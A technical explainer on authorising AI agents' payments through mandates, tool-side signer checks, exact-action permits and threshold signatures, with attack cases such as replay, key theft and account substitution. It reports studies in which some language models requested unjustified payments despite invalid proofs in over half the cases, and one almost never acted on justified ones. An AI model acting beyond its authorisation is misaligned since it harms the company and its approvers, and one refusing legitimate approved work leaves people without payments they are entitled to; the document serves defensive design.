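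A person or organisation signs a mandate stating what a particular agent may do. A mandate for the purchasing agent could contain these terms, simplified here:

```
tool        make_payment
payee       S-4471
amount      at most 400,000
treatment   ask a human
quota       400,000 in total
valid       1 to 31 October 2026
```

When the agent tries to pay, the intermediary checks the mandate's signature and dates, the payee, the amount and the quota. If every check passes, it lets the call through or holds it until a human confirms, depending on the treatment. It refuses all other calls, including those to tools the mandate doesn't name. No language model takes part in the decision. The person who confirms sees the relevant clause of the mandate next to the actual payment.

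Only one principal signs each mandate, so this isn't joint approval. If Alice signs the mandate and Ben confirms a payment, Alice has approved any payment within the limits, but only Ben has approved that specific payment. The company could require two people to confirm, though Racioppi doesn't describe this.

The system is still under construction, so there are no experimental results yet, but Racioppi has published an evaluation plan. Under the plan, the added delay should be no more than 5% of the median time a tool takes for 95% of automatic decisions, and the log should contain every call, even after parts of the system fail. Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm a held call and how often they give up, which matters because approvers may bypass a tiresome check.

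### The authorization hypergraph: counting signers at the tool

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the tool itself check the number of signers. They separate three questions about a system of AI agents: who can send messages to whom, which groups can authorise an action, and who can ask a tool to carry it out. For example, delivering Alice's approval to the payment service doesn't give an agent any right to approve.

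An authorization hypergraph represents the sufficient groups. A hypergraph is like a network diagram, except that one connection can join any number of members, so {Alice, Ben} is one connection and {Alice, Chitra} is another. It contains the same information as F, the family of sufficient sets.

Before it acts, the tool checks that the signatures cover the requested action and its details, that they are recent enough, and that the signers include a group whose approval is sufficient. Two signatures from the same person count as one. The tool verifies the signatures itself and doesn't rely on the agent's account of them.

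To test the check, Zhu and colleagues used simulated signers and 48 invented tasks. Each of four language models received 240 cases in which the action was unjustified and the proof of authorisation was invalid:

| Model | Requested the action | Action ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

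Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the tool rejects every invalid proof. The request rates are more informative. Two of the models tried to go ahead in more than half the cases, so a company shouldn't leave the check to the agent. After a refusal, the models chose a safe alternative all 257 times, but by then the researchers had told them the true situation.

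A valid proof can still support a false claim. Zhu and colleagues call the size of the smallest group whose approval is enough the "authority cut", which is two under the company's rule. In an experiment with 80 tasks, unjustified actions never ran when fewer signers than the cut were compromised, and always ran when the number reached the cut. Only Llama had passed the experiment's entry test, and that test selected partly for the expected behaviour, so the result confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence about other models.

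The agent also has to act on genuine approvals. In a separate study, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified under a 2-of-3 rule. A company using such an agent would make few bad payments, but it would also fail to make most of its legitimate ones.

### CONTINUITY: a permit for one exact action

A payment can go wrong after it passes every check. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a policy gateway that approves a transfer to "merchant 9". Another program should then replace that name with the merchant's bank account, but it inserts an attacker's account instead. If the system issues its permit after this substitution, the permit matches the attacker's payment.

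The design requires evidence for each change to a field that matters. In the example, a trusted directory would have to sign a statement that merchant 9 has this bank account. A verifier follows the whole path from the original grant of authority to the final action, then issues a single-use permit. The permit includes the digest of the exact action, who may use the permit, an expiry time and a one-time number.

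The last component, which acts on the outside world, checks the permit again immediately before acting. It also checks that the policy hasn't changed and that nobody has revoked the original grant.

Zheng and Yang simulated 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. With 20 variations of each, this made 2,560 attacks. They compared several combinations of checks, including these:

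| Checks | Attacks that caused a harmful action |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 100% |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway policy check plus permit | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

CONTINUITY also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred for further review all 200 tasks that had insufficient evidence. The full procedure took a median of about 7 milliseconds, without network delays or permanent storage.

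Zheng and Yang work for a security company, chose the faults themselves and used no language model. They warn that the zero result does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The other percentages also depend on which faults they chose. The test is more useful for showing which gaps each check leaves. For instance, when they left one route to the outside world unguarded, 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting caused harm again, although every check on the normal route still worked.

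The prototype doesn't handle authorisation by several people. A company that wanted to use it for the 2-of-3 rule would have to count the approvals before the verifier issued a permit.

### The amount changes after Alice approves

Alice approves $400,000. The agent then finds a late fee and changes the amount to $410,000, which Ben approves.

If the agent changes the amount after both people have signed, chaining may not expose the change, because Ben's token can still have a correct parent link, as it could when the agent misread the invoice. Action digests and threshold signatures do expose it. Each covers only one version of the order, so the signatures don't match the new one.

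To fix this in all three methods, the approvers sign the action digest or the full order it describes. The payment service computes the digest from the order it is about to send and accepts only approvals of that order. Chained records therefore need the digest as well as the link, and Alice has to approve the $410,000 herself.

This comparison has to run after the last program that can change the payment. If the service checks the digest and then replaces S-4471 with an account number, nobody has approved the account number. The approvers can sign the account number itself, or the service can require signed evidence from a trusted directory, as in CONTINUITY.

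The amount on Alice's screen might also differ from the amount in the order. In *OASNT* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the approver's device signs a digest of the displayed text and a digest of the action. If the company keeps that text, an auditor can compare it with the payment. To stop a mismatched payment, though, the payment service has to make the comparison before it pays.

### Somebody uses an approval for a second payment

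Thanks to the one-time number in the payment description, this month's approvals don't match next month's invoice for $400,000.

But the agent could also resubmit the old order with its old number. The digest and every signature would match, whichever method the approvers used, because a signature that verifies once will verify again. FROST's nonces don't prevent this, because they are there to protect the key shares.

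The payment service therefore needs a list of the one-time numbers it has already used. If several copies of the service are running, they have to share the list, and each must check a number and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise, two copies could find 7f3a91 unused and both pay. If somebody can send a threshold-signed order straight to the bank, the bank has to keep the list.

The *HARP-CORE Specification*, which covers human review of what a program is about to execute, combines one-time numbers with expiry times and a stored list. Once an order has expired, the service can delete its number from the list, because it would refuse the order anyway, so the list doesn't have to grow forever.

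Suppose the service marks the number as used, sends the order, and loses its connection before the bank replies. If it resends the order, the company may pay twice, but otherwise the supplier may go unpaid. CONTINUITY adds an identifier that stays the same for every retry, so the final component can return the earlier result instead of acting again. The bank would have to recognise this identifier too. Zheng and Yang's prototype avoids the hardest part of this problem because it acts only in a simulated world in its own memory, where an action can't partly succeed.

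### Alice withdraws before Ben approves

Alice approves at 09:00 and withdraws at 11:00 because the supplier's bank details look odd. Ben doesn't know this and approves at 14:00.

With chaining, Alice's token still verifies after she withdraws, and Ben's token still links correctly to it. HDP has no revocation, so neither token shows her withdrawal. With independent approvals, the service can remove Alice from the set of approvers and count again. If Chitra has also approved, the payment can go ahead under the 2-of-3 rule.

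With a threshold signature, Alice can refuse to take part until her device sends its signature share. After that, the coordinator can still combine her share with Ben's at 14:00. The finished signature doesn't show whether Alice was one of the signers, so the payment service can't tell whether her withdrawal matters. She also can't sign a cancellation with the group's key, because that takes two people. The company would have to give each approver a separate key for withdrawals and keep a signed record of who approved.

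Similarly, Karp (2026) argues that proof of authorisation may be enough to decide on a request, but that revoking one delegation in the middle of a chain takes more information.

The remedy is for the payment service to check for withdrawn approvals immediately before it sends the order. Alice withdraws her approval by signing a statement that contains the action digest. Checking when Ben approves would be too early, because Alice could still change her mind at 15:00. Zheng and Yang found that leaving out the final revocation check let this kind of fault through in all four settings.

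The service's list of withdrawn approvals also has to be recent. Mandato refuses an action if its revocation data is older than a set limit. According to Dalugoda, the Intent Provenance Protocol, an alternative to HDP, has agents query a revocation registry every five seconds by default and recommends another query just before a high-stakes action. Without that extra query, an agent could make a payment a few seconds after Alice withdrew her approval.

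Refusing to act on old information means a broken connection to the list stops payments. This seems acceptable for a $400,000 payment, but a company may prefer a looser limit for small, routine orders.

### One approval expires while another is awaited

Suppose that, as in the earlier chaining example, Alice's approval from Monday expires an hour before Ben approves on Tuesday.

With chaining, Alice can approve again, but her new token has only one parent link, so it can't refer to both her old token and Ben's. The company can link the new token to Ben's as a joint approval and not count her old one. With independent approvals, Alice signs again, and Ben's approval remains valid. A threshold signature has no separate expiry for each approver. Alice's share from Monday and Ben's from Tuesday produce a signature that verifies indefinitely.

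A common deadline avoids these differences. The agent's software can include it in the payment description:

```
{"amount":400000,"currency":"USD","one_time_number":"7f3a91","pay_before":"2026-10-09T17:00:00Z","payee":"S-4471"}
```

The action digest includes the deadline, so all the approvers sign the same deadline. The payment service must check the deadline against its own clock when it releases the payment, because the agent could supply a false time. If a threshold-signed order can reach the bank directly, the bank must make this check.

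The agent can't be the only one to check a proof's date. When Zhu and colleagues gave models out-of-date proofs, requests for the action fell by 73.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4 but by only 3.3 with Llama.

If Alice and Ben share a deadline and Ben misses it, setting a new one changes the digest, so Alice has to approve again too. A short deadline therefore leads to more repeat approvals, which people may give with little thought, but a long one leaves more time for the supplier's circumstances to change after Alice has checked them.

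### Running the checks together

If the service looks for withdrawals and then spends a minute preparing the order, Alice may withdraw during that minute. The service should therefore do the following as one step, during which no other program can change its lists:

1. Compute the action digest from the final order.
2. Refuse if the deadline has passed or the one-time number is already on the list.
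3. Count the eligible people who have approved this digest and haven't withdrawn.
4. Refuse if they don't satisfy the rule.
5. Mark the one-time number as used and release the order.

With a threshold signature, step 3 becomes a check of the signature and a search for withdrawn approvals. But approvers can avoid that search by sending the signed order to the bank themselves, so the bank should also refuse orders that don't come from the payment service.

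These steps are part of the payment service's own access control, so they don't create the second mechanism that Karp warned about. The service should also store what it found at each step, even when it refuses the payment. Dalugoda likewise requires blocked attempts to be recorded. An auditor could then see that Alice withdrew her approval at 11:00 and that the agent tried to pay anyway.

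## The three methods under the same tests

To compare the methods fairly, suppose that Alice, Ben and Chitra each use their own phone to approve actions under the 2-of-3 rule. With chaining and independent composition, each phone has a personal signing key, and every record contains the action digest of the $400,000 payment. With chaining, the second record also contains a label for the link and a digest of the first record, including its signature. With threshold signing, each phone has a FROST key share that the approvers created without a dealer.

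This is a stronger version of chaining than HDP offers today, so HDP does worse in some of the tests.

### A thief steals Alice's key or share

A thief who copies Alice's personal key can approve payments in her name. Each payment still needs Ben's or Chitra's approval, but an auditor can't distinguish the thief's signatures from Alice's. Because the records name the approvers, if the theft happened on 3 March, the auditor can concentrate on later payments that relied on Alice's approval and skip those that Ben and Chitra approved.

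The thief could also sign a false approval and date it 1 March. Chaining gives some protection, because Ben's record from 2 March contains the digest of Alice's genuine approval, so the thief can't replace that approval with a different one. Separate approvals need a timestamp from an outside service to show that they existed before the theft.

With threshold signing, there is no whole key to steal. This is a modest advantage over separate approvals, where a thief with one personal key can't complete a payment either. The advantage is larger when a company collects separate approvals and its payment service then signs the bank order with an ordinary key. A thief who copies that key can send money without any approvals, and splitting the key removes this weakness.

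After the theft, the approvers can refresh their shares without changing the bank's copy of the public key. But the auditor has a harder job, because no signature shows whose shares produced it. Every payment since 3 March is in doubt, including those that Ben and Chitra approved.

With any of the methods, the auditor needs to know about the theft. Dalugoda requires HDP issuers to keep old public keys and a history of any compromise, and auditors must consider that history even when a signature is mathematically valid. For threshold signing, the history should include stolen shares and the date of each refresh.

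### Ben denies having approved

Fernandez proves, in a theorem called "Non-Repudiability", that nobody can change a signed decision and keep a valid signature without breaking the signature scheme. Fernandez describes the theorem as showing that no one can deny a decision for which a valid signed record exists. The proof doesn't establish this, because Ben could still say that somebody else used his phone.

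With a personal signature, the dispute is therefore about who could use Ben's key. To settle it, the company needs records of how it registered the key and how the phone protected it, and of any notice it sent Ben afterwards. With chaining, Chitra's later record can also show that Ben's record existed when she signed. If she is honest, Ben can't claim that the company invented his approval after the dispute began.

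A FROST threshold signature alone doesn't show whether Ben approved the payment, so he remains a suspect. If Alice and Chitra approved it, a complete file of separate approvals supports his denial, because it contains their signatures and not his.

Improved versions of FROST can also prevent an attacker from framing an honest signer for a forgery. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes five security levels, the highest of which includes this protection. FROST with a dealer reaches the second-highest level. It can reach the highest if each signer also has an ordinary signing key to authenticate the commitments from round one. Wang and colleagues, who work for Solv Protocol, propose a variant that reaches the highest level without the extra key.

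These proofs still assume fewer dishonest signers than the threshold, so they don't protect Chitra if Alice and Ben pool their shares. The company needs separately signed approvals to answer Ben's denial.

### Somebody removes an approval or a refusal

A missing approval lowers the count, so at worst a properly approved payment looks unapproved.

With chaining, removing any approval except the last leaves a broken link. Dalugoda describes the same weakness in HDP's lists of hops, where a token still passes the integrity check after somebody removes hops from the end. He recommends comparing the last hop with the agent that presented the token. This catches somebody who presents an old copy, but not an agent that deletes the hops added after its own.

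With independent approvals, a missing one can't be detected unless a receipt lists them all. Nobody can remove an approver from a finished threshold signature, but the signature also wouldn't show that a third person had approved.

A missing refusal is more dangerous than a missing approval because it doesn't lower the count of approvals. If Chitra has a veto and somebody deletes her refusal, Alice's and Ben's approvals still look like a complete file. None of the three methods prevents this, because none records refusals unless the company has people sign them too. HDP has no field for a refusal, and a FROST signature exists only if enough people cooperated.

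A refusal is useful evidence even when it can't block the action. The agent might ask Chitra, who refuses because the bank details look odd, and then ask Ben, who doesn't notice and approves. The payment satisfies the 2-of-3 rule, but an auditor would want to know that one approver had objected and the agent had then asked another.

The phones should therefore sign refusals with the same care as approvals:

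```
{"action_digest":"sha256:c81e...","statement":"refuse"}
```

As with a withdrawal, Chitra has to use a personal key for this, not her FROST share.

Fernandez's design already treats refusal as a decision that a person signs, and distinguishes it from a halt that nobody has resolved. In one simulation, where software made the decisions, 727 of the 1,800 signed decisions were refusals, which a file containing only permissions would have left out.

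Somebody can delete a signed refusal as well. To make this detectable, the payment service can sign a closing record that lists everyone it asked:

```
{"action_digest":"sha256:c81e...","responses":{"Alice":"approve","Ben":"approve","Chitra":"refuse"}}
```

If someone didn't answer, the entry is "no reply". A dishonest service could write "no reply" for Chitra even though she refused, so the service should also send her phone a signed acknowledgement when it receives her refusal. She can then prove that the closing record is wrong. The service can keep closing records, like receipts, in an append-only log, which makes it harder to remove a whole request.

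### Emma replaces Chitra

Chitra leaves on 1 March and Emma takes over. With personal keys, the company closes Chitra's entry on the list of approvers and adds Emma's key. Alice and Ben don't have to do anything. Chitra's earlier approvals can remain valid. Fernandez's software accepts decisions dated before a signer's removal, with a note that the signer has since lost the role, and rejects later ones.

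This depends on the date being right. Chitra may still have her key and could sign a record today with a February date. A payment service that compares the date with its own clock will reject the record. If an auditor finds it in an archive years later, the auditor needs an outside timestamp, or a digest of it in someone else's February record, to show it is genuine. HDP avoids this problem if only a company server signs, because Chitra has no key to misuse.

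With threshold signing, Chitra's share still works with Alice's or Ben's old share after she is removed from a list, so Alice and Ben have to replace their shares and give Emma a new one. In the earlier small example, the refresh moved the shares to the line 7 + 7x (modulo 11), which gave Alice 3 and Ben 10. Emma could take position 4, where the line's value is 35, so her share would be 2 (modulo 11).

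Alice and Ben can give her this share without assembling the key. The height at position 4 equals −2 times Alice's share plus 3 times Ben's. They privately agree on a random number, say 5, which one adds and the other subtracts:

```
Alice sends   −2×3 + 5   = −1, which becomes 10
Ben sends     3×10 − 5   = 25, which becomes 3
Emma adds     10 + 3     = 13, which becomes 2
```

The random number hides Alice's and Ben's shares from Emma and cancels out when she adds. A real protocol also needs checks against wrong numbers. Emma gets position 4 rather than Chitra's old position, 3, so that nobody reading an old log confuses her with Chitra.

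The bank keeps the same public key and needn't know that anyone has left, which is convenient if many outsiders have a copy. But the secret hasn't changed, so if Ben's old share survives in a phone backup and Chitra obtains it, that share and her own old one can still produce valid signatures. A company that can't be sure the old shares are gone should create a new key and send the bank the new public key.

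The auditor also needs a dated record of the change, because signatures from before and after it verify under the same key.

### Outsiders must not learn who approved

Threshold signing does best in this test, because the bank and the supplier learn nothing about the approvers from the signature.

Separate approvals can reveal who approved an action even after the names are removed. If the same public key appears on every large payment, an outsider can tell that the same person keeps approving them, and may work out who it is. HDP can use the issuer's key and an internal code instead, but a code that appears repeatedly has the same weakness. A key's label can also reveal a name, as "alice-signing-key-v1" does.

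HDP tokens can also travel in the headers of web requests, which servers routinely copy into their logs. Dalugoda recommends protecting the tokens there like login credentials. He is considering adding an option to encrypt the approver's details so that only the audit system can read them. The company would then have to keep the decryption key for as long as it keeps the records.

A simpler solution is to keep the approvals inside the company and send outsiders only an order signed by the payment service. This hides the approvers as well as threshold signing does, but it brings back a single key that can release money, which threshold signing avoids.

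### An auditor works offline years later

Dalugoda designed HDP so that an auditor can check a token offline, using only the issuer's 32-byte public key. Issuers can publish their keys on a web page, but the page may not exist ten years later, so the archive needs its own trustworthy copy of each key.

An auditor can check the signatures with the key alone. To let the auditor check the joint approval, the archive must also hold whatever is needed to count the approvals and any record of refusals, withdrawals or thefts. For chained HDP tokens, it must also hold the record that explains the link.

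Software built for live decisions can mislead this auditor. Fernandez's program rejects any decision whose date differs from the program's clock by more than 300 seconds. This blocks old decisions during live use, but if the auditor ran the program years later, it would reject every genuine decision too. The auditor has to skip this check or run it with a trusted record of when the decision arrived.

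A threshold signature needs the least storage and still verifies under the same public key after the key shares are refreshed or staff change. But if nobody kept separate approvals, it may be impossible to recover the approvers' names later, because the coordinator's log may be gone and people may have forgotten who approved.

Privacy law can also affect which records remain. Dalugoda notes that HDP tokens may be personal data, and recommends fixed retention periods and a way to delete tokens on request. Separate approvals that name people raise the same issue. A threshold signature is easier to keep because it doesn't name its signers, but any approvals stored with it still name them.

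### What each method costs

With two approvers, FROST saves one 64-byte signature per payment. Over 10,000 payments that comes to 640,000 bytes, which hardly matters to a company. The saving matters more for large groups and on a blockchain, where space is expensive. Under a 67-of-100 rule, separate signatures take 4,288 bytes, while FROST still takes only 64. HDP adds a signature for every hop, and a receipt or closing record adds one more.

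FROST itself is fast. The developers of a Rust implementation timed its five versions on a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 9 5900X processor. For a 2-of-3 group, depending on the version, they measured:

```
Round one, per signer               0.08 to 0.51 milliseconds
Round two, per signer               0.12 to 0.75 milliseconds
Combining the signature shares      0.22 to 1.39 milliseconds
```

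If the signers' devices work at the same time, the computation takes 0.4 to 2.7 milliseconds in total. For a 667-of-1000 group, round two took 37 to 212 milliseconds per signer, and combining the shares took 32 to 197 milliseconds.

These figures leave out network time, and phones may be slower, but they do separate each signer's work from the coordinator's. NEAR One's *benchmarking models* (2026), on testing signature schemes, warns that each participant's work is hard to isolate when all the participants run one after another on a single machine. Wang and colleagues report that their variant is 64–79% faster than FROST if the devices do some of the work in advance, but for three approvers this would save a few milliseconds at most.

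People take far longer to answer a request than the computation takes. Suppose Alice needs one hour, Chitra two and Ben three. With separate approvals, the company asks everyone at once and has two approvals after two hours. With chaining, if each person sees the request only after the previous one has signed, Alice and Chitra need three hours and Alice and Ben need four. With FROST, the company can also have two decisions after two hours, but the payment then waits until both phones are online.

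Setting up FROST takes more organisation than computing. On the same desktop computer, a dealer created keys for a 2-of-3 group in 0.24 to 1.56 milliseconds. Without a dealer, all three approvers have to take part in a joint procedure, which the company has to document. With personal keys, each approver can create a key alone, and the company only has to register it reliably. An HDP deployment can start with a single issuer key, which is easiest to set up but makes everyone depend on the issuer.

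### Choosing and combining the methods

The table uses the same assumptions as the tests. Each method also needs the company's rule and a dated list of eligible people.

| Test or cost | Chaining | Independent composition | Threshold signing with FROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief has one key or share | Can give one false approval | Can give one false approval | Can't sign alone, but the auditor can't tell which signatures used the share |
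| Ben denies approving | His signature is evidence against him | His signature is evidence against him | No evidence either way |
| Approval missing from the file | Broken link, unless it was the last | No trace without a receipt | No trace of an extra approver |
| Refusal missing from the file | No trace without a closing record | No trace without a closing record | No trace without a closing record |
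| Emma replaces Chitra | Company updates the list of keys | Company updates the list of keys | Alice and Ben replace their shares, and the public key stays the same |
| Outsider sees the signed record | Can link approvals by the same person | Can link approvals by the same person | Sees one signature that doesn't identify anyone |
| Offline audit years later | Needs the approvers' keys and the meaning of the link | Needs the approvers' keys | Needs one key, proof of the threshold and a separate record of names |
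| Signatures for two approvers | 128 bytes, two checks | 128 bytes, two checks | 64 bytes, one check |
| Communication | One exchange per approver, in turn | One exchange per approver, in parallel | Two rounds, the first possible in advance |
| Wait in the example | 3 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours, then until both phones are online |

Chaining is the better choice when the order of approvals matters, for example if a manager may approve only after the finance department has checked the bank details. It also suits two companies that have no service they both trust to issue a receipt.

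Independent composition suits most payments inside one company. The records name the approvers, people can answer in any order, and the company can change its rule or replace someone without involving the other approvers. The company can also require signed refusals from the start.

Threshold signing is the better choice when the receiver accepts only one key, when that key would otherwise exist whole in one place, or when the signature must be public without revealing the approvers' names. A shared cryptocurrency wallet may meet all three conditions. If the company must also name the approvers, it needs a second record or a scheme that identifies the signers.

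If the company combines separate approvals with a threshold signature for the $400,000 payment, it can include refusals too:

1. Each approver's phone signs an approval or refusal of the action digest with a personal key.
2. The payment service checks the responses and sends two valid approvals to the phones of the people who gave them.
3. Both phones check the approvals against the bank order, then sign the order together with FROST.
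4. The payment service stores the approvals, any refusals and a closing record, and sends the bank only the order with its threshold signature.

The two approvals and the threshold signature take 192 bytes, and the two rounds of FROST come on top of the first exchange.

The auditor still can't confirm that the people who signed the approvals also produced the threshold signature. Alice and Chitra might have approved the order while the signature was made with Alice's and Ben's shares. The check in step 3 makes this unlikely, because an uncompromised phone won't take part in signing unless its owner's approval is one of the two.

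If both secrets are on the same phone, a thief who breaks into it gets both. The company could store the personal key on a separate hardware device, but this makes approving less convenient. If the bank can check two named signatures itself and the company doesn't mind the bank knowing the approvers, the separate approvals are enough and FROST adds little.
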